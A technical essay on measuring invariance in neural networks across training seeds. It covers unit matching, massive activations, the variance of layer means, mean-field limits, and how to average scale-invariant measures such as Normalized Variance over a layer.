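*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives conditions under which every unit would have a counterpart. It considers a classifier whose inputs come from a set of hidden variables. Under its assumptions about the data, the best solution gives each variable its own unit if the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. Two such networks would differ only in the order and positive scale of their units, so one-to-one assignment would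 work perfectly. Without the two conditions on activations, the theory guarantees only that the units are weighted sums of the variables, and each network can use different sums. With fewer units than relevant variables, even that guarantee generally fails. If Dravid and colleagues are right that real networks represent more features than they have units, those networks are closer to this last case.

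Researchers often try to undo such mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Matching these directions instead of units helps, but some directions still have no match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds. The share of directions with a match across seeds fell from 91.8% with a dictionary of 512 directions to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

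### Massive activations

A handful of coordinates in a language model's residual stream play a role that recurs so reliably that researchers can recognize it without computing correlations. At a single token, usually the first, these coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, and the values hardly change from one text to another. These values, called massive activations, accompany a pattern known as an attention sink. An attention head's weights over tokens must add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight collects at a token with little content.

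McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these values through training. They analysed published Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained smaller models themselves, including two instances with 51 million parameters. The coordinates with the largest values at the sink token depended on the seed:

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
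|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

No two of the three Pythia-410m instances share a coordinate. This fits the earlier argument that Adam favours the coordinate axes but no particular axis. Three sets of three drawn at random from the model's 1,024 coordinates would have no overlap about 97% of the time. The two 51M instances share coordinate 399. With 512 coordinates, an overlap would occur by chance in about one comparison in 57, so this single case is only weak evidence of a preferred position.

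The coordinate numbers changed with the seed, as did the layer where the massive activation first appeared and the position of the sink token. Some instances had one such coordinate, and others had two or three.

Within a single run, by contrast, the coordinates settle early. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that finished largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In one of the 51M instances, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 of 40,000. The top three were also the same for ten unrelated texts. Someone who studied only one instance could easily conclude that coordinate 357 has a special function in Pythia-410m.

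The size of the massive activation is far more regular than its location. In the 51M model, a smooth five-parameter curve fit the ratio of the largest value to the median with an R² of 0.999. The activation's peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the weight decay would about halve the peak.

The effect is also spread over several coordinates. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m, setting one of the top three to zero reduced the attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Setting all three to zero reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate reductions. In the 51M model, removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square of the sink token's values by only about 5%. That overall size, not any single coordinate, determined how strongly the token damped the gradients passing through it during training.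 McClendon and colleagues conclude that a massive activation is a role that different coordinates can fill. They could not explain why some early candidates survive and others fade.

A researcher could match coordinate 357 in one instance with coordinate 110 in another because both hold the largest value at the sink. But if one instance has one such coordinate and another has three, one-to-one matching leaves two of the three without a counterpart, even though both networks perform the same function. Matching by correlation might fail to pair coordinates 357 and 110 if the sink is at different tokens in the two instances, because the coordinates would then peak at different points in the same text.

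### What a match can support

If a unit has a close counterpart in several instances, a researcher can compare its Normalized Variance across them directly and describe how much that unit varies between seeds. The objection to layer means is right for such units, because averaging loses this information. It might lose a good deal in the first layer of Li and colleagues' image classifiers, where 83% of units had a match above 0.5.

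Results for matched units do not extend to the rest of the layer, because matching selects units by their behaviour. If 5% of a layer's units have counterparts and an average NV of 0.2, while the other 95% have an average of 0.8, the layer mean is 0.77. A study of the matched units alone would report 0.2 and make the layer look highly invariant. Matched units could also have a higher average NV than the rest, and measuring them alone would not show which was the case. Comparing larger models would add another problem, because the share of units that can be matched changes with model size.

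Forcing every unit into a pair does not solve this. The NV of A2 and B2 in the first example might differ because training produced different levels of invariance, or because the two units do different things. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Quiroga and colleagues stated it. Some units can be compared one by one, but in deep layers and large language models most cannot, at least with the methods tried so far.

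Because some units have no counterpart in another network, a comparison that includes every unit can't rely on matching them in pairs. Li and colleagues found an early sign that networks can be compared without pairs. Within each of their image classifiers, the average activation varied considerably from unit to unit, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical in all the networks, including in layers where most units had no counterpart.

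## Why a layer mean varies less than its units

If a measure's values have the same distribution in two layers, the layer means are equal, regardless of which unit has which value. A layer mean is therefore stable across seeds to the extent that the distribution of values is. In Li and colleagues' classifiers, the distributions of average activations were nearly the same.

### The variance of a layer mean

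For a layer of n units, let mᵢ be the value of the measure for unit i. The layer mean is

M = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Reordering the units leaves M unchanged, but the units' values can also differ between seeds. Averaging cancels changes specific to single units, but not changes that all units share. Suppose a layer of three units has Normalized Variance (NV) values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 with one seed, and 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 with another. The mean rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because every value is 0.4 higher. If instead one unit's value had risen by 0.4 and another's had fallen by 0.4, the mean would have stayed at 0.4.

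To separate the two, we can write each unit's value as

mᵢ = μ + S + Pᵢ

μ is the average over all seeds, which is the same for every unit because the units are exchangeable. S is the shared part, a single number for each instance that raises or lowers the values of all its units together. For example, if NV falls during training, an instance that learns faster than usual will have lower values throughout the layer. Pᵢ is the private part, which is independent from unit to unit.

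Let s² be the variance of one unit's value over seeds, and r the fraction of it that comes from S. The variance of S is then rs², and the variance of each private part is (1 − r)s². Averaging n copies of S gives S again, so its variance stays at rs². The private parts are independent, so the variance of their sum is n(1 − r)s², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². Adding the two results gives

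Var(M) = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The fraction r is also the correlation, over seeds, between the values of any two units in the layer.

In a layer of 512 units with r = 0, the standard deviation of the mean is s/√512, or 0.044s. With r = 0.01 it is 0.109s, as if the layer had only about 84 independent units. A correlation of 0.01 is very weak, with one unit's value accounting for a ten-thousandth of another's variance, but it more than doubles the standard deviation of the mean because it applies to all 130,816 pairs of units. The table gives the standard deviation of the layer mean as a multiple of s.

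| Units in the layer | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.338 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.319 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.317 |

As n grows, the standard deviation of the mean approaches s√r and never falls below it. With r = 0.01, the mean of a layer of any size varies at least as much as the mean of 100 independent units. In a layer of 512 units, the shared part contributes as much variance as all the private parts combined when r is about 0.002.

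We can't estimate r from a single trained network, because S is the same for all its units and the spread of values within the layer comes only from the private parts. If r is 0.01, dividing the standard deviation among the 512 units by √512 gives about 0.044s, while the actual standard deviation of the layer mean over seeds is 0.109s.

Units can also compensate for one another. In the |x| network, each unit's mean activation is 2 for half of the seeds and 0 for the other half, so s² = 1. When one unit's mean is 2, the other's is 0, so the correlation is −1. The formula gives a variance of 1 × (−1 + 2/2) = 0, which is correct because the layer mean is always 1. The formula still holds with r as the correlation, though a negative r can't be a share of the variance.

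### Shared variation before training

*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) shows that random starting weights are enough to produce a shared part. On a fixed input, the units of the first hidden layer are independent because each has its own random weights. Units in the second layer also have their own weights, but they all receive the same first-layer activations. If those activations are large in one instance, the sums in the second layer tend to be large too.

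Once the earlier layers are fixed, the sums in a layer (before the activation function) are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

V = C_b + (C_W/n)(σ(z₁)² + … + σ(zₙ)²)

where z₁ to zₙ are the previous layer's sums, and C_b and C_W set the scale of the random biases and weights. V is the same for every unit in the layer but differs between seeds. It contains the mean of the squared activations in the previous layer, so it becomes steadier when that layer is wider.

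For a ReLU network without biases, r follows directly from this formula. Let the measure be the square of a unit's sum on one fixed input, and let C_W be 2, a common choice that keeps activations at a steady size from layer to layer. Each hidden layer then multiplies V by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. With k hidden layers below, and V scaled to average 1, its variance is v = (1 + 5/n)ᵏ − 1, and

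r = v / (2 + 3v)

With 512 units in every layer, r is 0 in the first layer, about 0.005 in the second and about 0.044 in the eleventh. The mean over the second layer therefore varies as much as the mean of 148 independent units, and the mean over the eleventh as much as the mean of 22. Widening only the second layer could raise its equivalent number of independent units from 148 to at most 208. Doubling the width of both the first and second layers raises it to 294, because this also halves r. So a layer mean becomes stable when the whole network is wide, not just that layer.

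NV avoids some of this variation because it does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. However, the random weights also affect how similarly a layer responds to different inputs, such as an image and its rotated copy, and this similarity affects NV.

Hanin finds more generally that correlations between units grow with the ratio of depth to width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the same ratio and says that correlations within a layer come entirely from finite width. They disappear if width grows while depth stays fixed, but may remain if both grow in proportion. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) shows that in the latter case, the covariance shared by a layer's units stays random even as depth and width go to infinity.

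In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) proves that, if the added results are suitably scaled, the shared covariance converges to a fixed value as width and depth both grow. Layer means are therefore less suitable for a very deep plain network than for a residual network of the same depth and width, at least before training.

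### What training does to the shared part

Training links the units further, because every weight update depends on the network's error, which depends on all the units. Mean-field theory, named after a method in physics that replaces many interactions with their average, explains why this link can weaken as layers get wider.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of N units and the output

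g(x) = (1/N)(c₁σ(w₁·x) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x))

The update for a unit depends on its own weights, the current training example and the error y − g(x), where y is the correct answer. The other units affect the update only through g, which is an average over all N units. When N is large, this average hardly depends on any one unit or on the particular starting weights. Each unit therefore trains almost as if the changes in the rest of the network were fixed in advance, and units that start out independent stay nearly independent.

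Their theorem concerns the distribution of the units' weights after training for a time t, written μₜᴺ. As N grows, it approaches a limit μ̄ₜ that depends on the starting distribution, the data and the training procedure, but not on the seed. For large N,

μₜᴺ ≈ μ̄ₜ + η̄ₜ/√N

where η̄ₜ is a random Gaussian correction. With only one hidden layer, a unit's activations depend only on its own input weights, so a measure is a function of those weights and the layer mean is the average of that function over μₜᴺ. If the function is smooth enough, the standard deviation of the layer mean is proportional to 1/√N, and a layer 100 times as wide has a mean ten times as stable.

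This result requires only that r shrink at least as fast as 1/N. If r were 2/N, for example, the variance of the mean would be about 3s²/N, which is three times the variance for independent units but still vanishes as the layer grows. A correlation that stayed at 0.01 at every network width would contradict the theorem.

The assumptions are strong. The output must be scaled by 1/N, and the data, the activation function and all its derivatives must be bounded. The starting weights must be independent draws from one bounded distribution, each training step must use a fresh example, and the number of steps must grow in proportion to N. In *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for gradient descent and note that ReLU does not meet their smoothness conditions.

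The condition on the number of steps matters for the shared part of the variation. Each training example changes all the units at once, so the random choice of examples makes them vary together. In the theorem, each step moves a unit by an amount proportional to 1/N, and there are about N steps. The random parts of these steps have a total variance proportional to N × 1/N² = 1/N, which vanishes as the network grows. But people who double the width of a real network don't usually double the number of steps. If the seed also determines the order of the data, some shared variation may therefore remain at any width.

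Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give a formula for the limiting variance as the sum of two terms. One comes from the random starting weights and the other from the mini-batches, the small groups of examples that training uses at each step. The mini-batch term is inversely proportional to the batch size.

Their main result extends the theorem from averages to nonlinear quantities computed from the distribution of units. One such quantity is a layer's mean Transformation Variance (TV) divided by its mean Sample Variance (SV). If the means are 2 and 8, the ratio is 0.25. If the first rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, the exact ratio is 0.2561, and a straight-line approximation gives 0.2563. When the errors in both means are of order 1/√N, the approximation improves with width, and the error in the ratio is also of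 order 1/√N. The same reasoning applies to any quantity that has such a straight-line approximation near the limit. The largest value in the layer doesn't have one, because a single extreme unit can change it however many other units there are. Like the theorem, the extension is restricted to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth bounded activation function, trained on fresh mini-batches.

All these theorems keep the training time fixed as the width grows. The usual proofs bound the squared difference between the finite network and its limit by a multiple of eᵀ/N, where T is the training time. Keeping that bound the same while T rises from 5 to 15 would take about 22,000 times as many units. This is a worst case. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) proves that the required width grows only polynomially with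 the training time and the number of inputs when a few fixed units can express the function to learn and some stability conditions hold.

Chen and colleagues also find that if a network eventually fits its training data exactly, the variation in its outputs on those data eventually becomes smaller than order 1/√N. This result doesn't apply to layer means, because networks can agree on every training example while their hidden units differ in average invariance.

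### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, a chance fluctuation in one layer affects later layers through the activations and earlier layers through the gradients. *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) derives the limiting fluctuations for fully connected networks of any depth. They are still of order 1/√N, but fluctuations in different layers depend on one another. The proof assumes gradient descent without mini-batches, smooth activation functions and mean-field scaling.

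A framework called Tensor Programs covers many more architectures. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains its central theorem, which is that the units of a wide layer behave as if they were independent when one averages a suitable function over them, although they are not strictly independent. The version in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) requires the function to be pseudo-Lipschitz, which roughly means that its slope grows no faster than a polynomial. TV and SV meet this condition because they are built from squares of activations, so the theorem applies directly to their layer means. It does not apply directly to the layer mean of NV, because NV is a ratio and can change abruptly when its denominator is close to zero.

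Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate how much layer averages vary across seeds in deep networks that learn features, meaning that training substantially changes what the hidden units respond to. Their formula combines the variance that a layer's average would have if its units were independent draws with the sensitivity of each layer's average to changes in other layers' averages and in the network's errors. The independent-draws variance corresponds to the private part of each unit in the formula for Var(M), while changes elsewhere in the network shift all the layer's units together.

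In a four-layer linear network, the variance accumulated from layer to layer, and more so when feature learning was stronger. But stronger feature learning also made the averages larger, and they varied less relative to their size. In two-layer networks trained on a single example, the squared deviations from the infinite-width prediction shrank in proportion to 1/N, as the theory requires.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight instances of a six-layer convolutional network at each of several widths on CIFAR10. The wider networks learned faster, and their outputs varied more between seeds at a given moment in training. At equal training accuracy, however, the wider networks varied less. A comparison of layer means should likewise account for how far each network has progressed in training, since the speed of learning can shift the measure in all the units at once.

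Bordelon and Pehlevan say their derivation has a physicist's level of rigour, short of a formal proof. They also warn that its leading terms become inaccurate when the number of training examples is comparable to the width. This seriously limits its use for image classifiers, which often have a few hundred channels per layer and tens of thousands of training images.

### Evidence from realistic networks

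Few people train networks with mean-field scaling. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that standard weight scaling remains dominant. If a network with standard scaling were infinitely wide and trained in sufficiently small steps, its hidden units would keep the features they had at random initialization. Real networks with this scaling do learn features, probably because their width is finite and their steps are larger, so the infinite-width limit describes them poorly.

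The maximal update parameterization (μP) extends mean-field scaling to deep networks. It adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that the amount of feature learning does not depend on width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used it to test the mean-field prediction that the units in a wide layer act as independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on the starting weights. They trained networks of many widths and looked for the width beyond which the training error hardly changed:

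| Task | Approximate width | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small photographs) | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet | 512 | Four passes with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103 (language modelling) | 4,000 | One pass |

People use these widths in practice. For CIFAR-5m, Vyas and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the units' sums, before the activation function, in the last block of a ResNet. It was a bell curve at the start of training. By the end it had shifted and was no longer bell-shaped, but it was nearly the same at every width.

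On ImageNet and in language modelling, networks of different widths agreed only early in training. Narrow networks then fell behind the wider ones, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. Repeating the data made the differences larger. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on a subset of 200,000 images, performance on the training images did not converge even at the largest widths. Many experiments on small image datasets repeat the same images dozens of times, so they are closer to this case than to a single pass through fresh data.

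The variance of the networks' outputs across seeds was inversely proportional to width. But averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not reproduce the output of a wide one, so width changes the typical network as well as the spread around it. Two groups of instances that differ in width may therefore have different layer means, even if each group's mean is very stable.

Vyas and colleagues also found that, early in training on CIFAR-5m, networks of different widths showed the same ups and downs from individual batches. This suggests that widening a network does not average out the effect of data order. This is expected when the number of steps stays the same.

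Their evidence for a small r is indirect. They pooled the units of eight networks to plot the distribution of sums, and a pooled distribution can look the same at every width even if the eight layer means differ noticeably. A correlation of 0.01 would not show up in such a plot.

Later papers describe μP similarly. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) cites two studies, one by Vyas and colleagues, as evidence that μP networks reach their infinite-width behaviour at realistic sizes, while networks with standard scaling deviate from theirs. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) adds that finite μP networks stay close to the infinite-width limit through long periods of training, in both the function they learn and their gradient statistics.

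Li and colleagues trained their classifiers before μP existed, so their result is encouraging for networks with standard scaling. However, it covers only four networks and one measure. No theorem yet gives a value of r for the mean NV of an ordinary deep network, so researchers have to train several instances and measure how much the layer mean varies.

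## Which measures can be averaged, and how

Some of the difference between two instances' layer means can arise because the measure depends on how units are scaled, not only on what the network computes. In the |x| network, rescaling one unit raised the layer's mean activation from 1 to 3, although the network still computed |x|. If training can produce either version, two instances' means may differ for this reason alone.

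Averaging a measure over a layer removes the effect of the units' order, which training leaves arbitrary. The layer mean is comparable across separately trained networks only if the measure doesn't depend on anything else that training leaves arbitrary, such as the scale of each unit. Averaging can't remove the effect of scale, because rescaling one unit changes its term in the sum and no other term changes to compensate. The measure therefore has to stay the same when any unit is rescaled on its own.

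Klabunde and colleagues' general rule is that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations that turn a layer into an equivalent one. A measure with too few invariances will show differences between equivalent layers, while one with too many will miss differences between layers that aren't equivalent.

Common measures break this rule when units are rescaled. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) multiplied the activations of every unit in three trained image classifiers by random factors between 0 and 2, adjusted the weights to keep the outputs the same, and compared the last hidden layer of each network with its rescaled copy on 25,000 images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how alike two layers' activations are on the same inputs, was between 0.90 and 0.94 instead of 1, though still far above the 0.36 to 0.54 for pairs of different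 architectures. None of the seven hidden-layer measures that returned a usable value gave a perfect match.

### Removing a unit's scale

Raw Transformation Variance (TV) depends heavily on scale. In the main network Quiroga and colleagues tested, TV was much lower in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones, and much lower on MNIST than on CIFAR10. It also differed mildly between rotation, scaling and translation. They attributed the difference between datasets to MNIST's uniform backgrounds. Sample Variance (SV) followed the same pattern and was similar in magnitude to TV in each layer, which is why dividing one by the other helps. Their 2019 paper adds that even units in the same layer can differ a lot in scale, so a few large units could dominate a raw mean.

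The algebra of the division is short. Suppose we multiply every activation a of a unit by c and add a constant d. The mean ā becomes cā + d, so each deviation from the mean becomes

(ca + d) − (cā + d) = c(a − ā)

The constant disappears, and every variance grows by a factor of c². This applies to each row and each column of the unit's table, so

NV = c²TV / c²SV = TV / SV

The factor c can be negative, so Normalized Variance (NV) is also unchanged by the sign flips that tanh units allow. The mean of NV over a hidden layer therefore stays the same under every reordering, rescaling and sign flip that preserves the network's function. Quiroga and colleagues' network uses ELU, which has no rescaling symmetry, so there the division mainly makes layers and datasets comparable and keeps large units from dominating.

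They considered other ways to combine the two variances. One was the difference TV − SV, squashed into a fixed range. This still depends on scale. If TV = 2 and SV = 8, the difference is −6, but it becomes −600 if the activations are ten times larger. Another was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It doesn't depend on scale, but it is useless for units with a mean of zero, and many networks are designed to have such units.

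Quiroga and colleagues also say that standard deviations can replace variances for numerical stability without changing the interpretation. That is reasonable for a single unit but not for a layer mean. If all of a unit's rows have the same variance, and so do all its columns, the ratio of standard deviations is the square root of NV. A layer with NVs of 0 and 1 then has a mean of 0.5 either way, but a layer with two NVs of 0.36 has a mean of 0.36 with variances and 0.6 with standard deviations. The second layer therefore looks more invariant than the first with variances and less invariant with standard deviations, so researchers should not compare layer means across the two versions.

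Other measures use the same trick. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of images:

SI = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other + ε)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most on average, μ_other is its mean activation for the remaining classes, and ε is 0.0000001. Means of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5, and so do means of 30 and 10. Unlike NV, this index changes if we add a constant to the activations, but adding a constant is not a symmetry of ReLU units.

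### Dividing before or after averaging

There are two ways to get from the variances of n units to one number for the layer:

mean of ratios = (TV₁/SV₁ + … + TVₙ/SVₙ) / n

ratio of sums = (TV₁ + … + TVₙ) / (SV₁ + … + SVₙ)

Since TV = SV × NV for each unit, the ratio of sums is also an average of the NVs, weighted by SV, so a unit whose activations vary widely between images counts for more. The Python library scikit-learn offers a similar choice in its function `sklearn.metrics.r2_score`, which can score predictions of several quantities at once. It weights the quantities equally by default but can weight them by variance instead.

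The two averages can differ greatly. For example, a layer of two uncorrelated units with TVs of 0 and 2 and SVs of 9 and 1 has NVs of 0 and 2. The mean of ratios is 1, while the ratio of sums is 2/10 = 0.2.

Rotating the layer's axes (not the image) by 45° replaces the units u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Because u and v are uncorrelated, each new unit's variance is the average of the two old variances. Both new units then have a TV of 1, an SV of 5 and an NV of 0.2, so the mean of ratios falls to 0.2, while the ratio of sums does not change.

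If we go back to the original axes and triple the activations of v, its TV rises to 18 and its SV to 9. Its NV is still 2, so the mean of ratios is still 1, but the ratio of sums rises to 18/18 = 1.

| Version of the layer | TVs | SVs | Mean of ratios | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2 | 9, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Axes rotated by 45° | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| v tripled | 0, 18 | 9, 9 | 1 | 1 |

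So rescaling the units doesn't change the mean of ratios, and the ratio of sums stays the same under rotation of the activation space. The latter is true because the variances of all units add up to the average squared distance of the layer's activation vector from its mean, and rotation preserves distances. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) builds a whole-layer measure on this idea. For each image, it takes the average distance between the activation vectors of the rotated copies and their mean, then divides by the average distance between the vectors of different images. Kvinge and colleagues also tried cosine similarity in place of distance, and this choice affected whether networks that started from pretrained weights came out as more invariant than networks that started from random ones.

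The right order of division depends on which symmetries a layer has. In a convolutional layer with ReLU, rescaling multiplies all positions of a channel by the same factor, while different channels can have different factors. Summing variances within a channel is therefore safe, and summing them across channels is not. Quiroga and colleagues do exactly this, combining the variances within each channel and then averaging the ratios over the layer. They wanted to keep single positions from dominating, but the symmetries lead to the same procedure. (The 2019 paper argues for a sum over positions rather than a mean. As the 2023 paper points out, this makes no difference to NV, because the number of positions cancels.)

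Averaging over a whole network also requires deciding how much each layer should count. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages within each layer first and then across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the result. If a layer of 64 units has a mean of 0.2 and a layer of 512 units has a mean of 0.6, pooling all the units gives 0.56, while averaging the two layer means gives 0.4.

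### When the axes are arbitrary

The residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm has a rotation symmetry, so the ratio of sums is the safer choice there. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows how unreliable a statistic can be when it depends on the axes. The statistic counts how many directions in the activations carry real structure. It compares the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along its main directions) with the eigenvalues after shuffling each coordinate's values separately. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance and, on average, removes the covariances between coordinates.

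If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, the eigenvalues are also 9 and 1. Shuffling leaves them unchanged on average, so no direction stands out. After a 45° rotation, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. The eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, but shuffling now removes the covariance and leaves both at about 5. The eigenvalue of 9 then stands out, so the count of directions that stand out rises from 0 to 1, although the data have the same shape.

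Karasan rotated the residual streams of several small language models without changing their outputs. In the test that isolates the effect of rotation, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed. The full procedure uses the count to decide whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer, and a typical rotation changed 26% of those decisions. Reshuffling with a new seed changed none of them. Alternative scores based only on lengths and inner products changed by less than 0.0000001.

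Karasan's criterion is that a statistic should stay the same under any change to the network that preserves its function. This is stricter than requiring the statistic to stay the same under the variation between training runs. Adam favours the standard axes, so separately trained transformers are unlikely to be random rotations of one another, and a mean of ratios over the residual stream could be quite stable across seeds. The mean would then partly describe the axes Adam favours, which is fine for comparing networks trained the same way but misleading as a description of the function.

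A measure can be unaffected by both rotation and rescaling if it uses covariances as well as variances. Let T be the matrix with the TVs on its diagonal and the corresponding covariances elsewhere, and let S be the same for the SVs. The trace of S⁻¹T (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n stays the same when any invertible matrix mixes the units. It is 1 in all three versions of the example. However, S must have an inverse, which requires many inputs for a wide layer. Klabunde and colleagues relay a more general objection to measures that are unchanged by all invertible matrices. When a layer has more units than there are inputs, such a measure can't distinguish between any two sets of activations of full rank.

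Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, object to any averaging over units, because it treats them as independent while networks spread geometric information across many units. The ratio of sums only partly answers this objection. The example layer, which has one completely invariant direction, has a ratio of 0.2, but so does a layer of two uncorrelated units that each have a TV of 1 and an SV of 5, which has no invariant direction.

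Their alternative finds patterns in a layer's activations that correlate strongly between an image and its transformed copy. The first score measures how strong the correlations are, and the second also measures whether the patterns coincide. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the first score started at about 0.95 and fell with depth, while the second rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The early layers thus kept most of the information about a transformed image but stored it differently. NV can be high both when a transformation destroys information and when it only moves it, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

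### Dead units and infinite ratios

NV has no natural value for a dead unit. A unit with a TV of 2c² and an SV of 10c² has an NV of 0.2 for every c above zero, but 0/0 when c is zero. Another unit's NV could stay at 3 as its TV and SV shrink to zero. The value of 1 that Quiroga and colleagues assign is therefore a convention, and it affects the layer mean. In a layer of 100 units where 90 have an NV of 0.2 and 10 are dead, the mean is 0.28. If 50 are dead and the other 50 have an NV of 0.2, the mean is 0.6, so an instance can look less invariant just because more of its units are dead.

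The small constant ε in the selectivity index gives dead units a score of 0. Adding such a constant to the denominator of NV would also give them a 0, but for NV this means perfect invariance, so an instance with more dead units would look more invariant. The constant would also make NV depend on scale for units with very small variances. The simplest remedy is to leave dead units out of the mean and report their number separately. The ratio of sums needs no special treatment for dead units because they add nothing to either sum.

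Some units are active but don't affect the output. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes networks with extra coordinates that the classifier doesn't read. These coordinates changed the measured invariance of the whole representation but left the classifier's outputs exactly the same. If a layer had two useful units with an average NV of 0.2, adding two unread units with an NV of 1 would raise the layer mean to 0.6. No measure that uses only a layer's activations can detect unread units, because whether a unit is read depends on the weights after the layer.

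Infinite ratios do more damage, because a single one makes the mean of the whole layer infinite. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for every upright image and 3 for every rotated one. Each column of its table is constant, so SV is 0, while TV is 4.5 with two columns, and NV is therefore infinite. In 2019 Quiroga and colleagues thought such cases very hard to find in practice. By 2023 they considered them possible in common datasets, especially synthetic or heavily preprocessed ones. If every image has a black border, for example, a position near the edge may always receive black input until a shift or a change of size moves something else there. When Quiroga and colleagues shrank images, they filled the new borders with reflections instead of a constant colour, to keep the pixels closer to the original data. Summing over a channel also helps, because the ratio is then infinite only if SV is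 zero at every position.

A very small SV is harder to notice than a zero. If 511 units in a layer have an NV of 0.4 and the remaining unit has a TV of 0.5 and an SV of 0.001, the remaining unit's NV is 500. This raises the layer mean from 0.4 to 1.38. The same unit has almost no effect on the ratio of sums unless the other units' variances are tiny too.

### Outliers and the choice of average

For measures that keep the scale of the activations, outliers come from units with large activations. If 1,023 channels have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 1,000, the mean is 2,023/1,024, or about 1.98, while the median is still 1. If three of the 1,024 channels have a magnitude of 1,000, the mean is 3.93. The mean could easily differ this much between seeds, since the instances that McClendon and colleagues compared had between one and three channels with massive activations.

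The ratio of sums has the same weakness. Suppose the 1,023 ordinary channels each have an SV of 1 and an NV of 0.2, and the large one has an SV of 1,000,000 and an NV of 0.9. The ratio of sums is then 0.90, almost exactly the large channel's NV, while the mean of ratios is 0.20. Units with large activations don't distort the mean of ratios, but units with a small SV can.

The median limits the effect of either kind of outlier. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging, is a compromise between the median and the ordinary mean. A top-fraction mean averages only the units that score best, which for NV are those with the lowest values. All of these ignore the order of the units, so the argument for layer means applies to them as well as it does to the ordinary mean. We can compare them using ten units with NVs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5,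 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5, and two alternative changes. The first raises the highest value to 51.5, as a tiny SV might. The second instead lowers the three highest values to 0.5, as training on more rotated images might.

| Average | Original | Highest value raised to 51.5 | Three highest lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 5.50 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
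| Top-fraction mean (three most invariant units) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The outlier doesn't affect the median or the top-fraction mean, but neither reflects a real change in almost a third of the units. The trimmed mean reflects part of that change. The ordinary mean reflects it most strongly, but a single bad ratio makes the ordinary mean useless.

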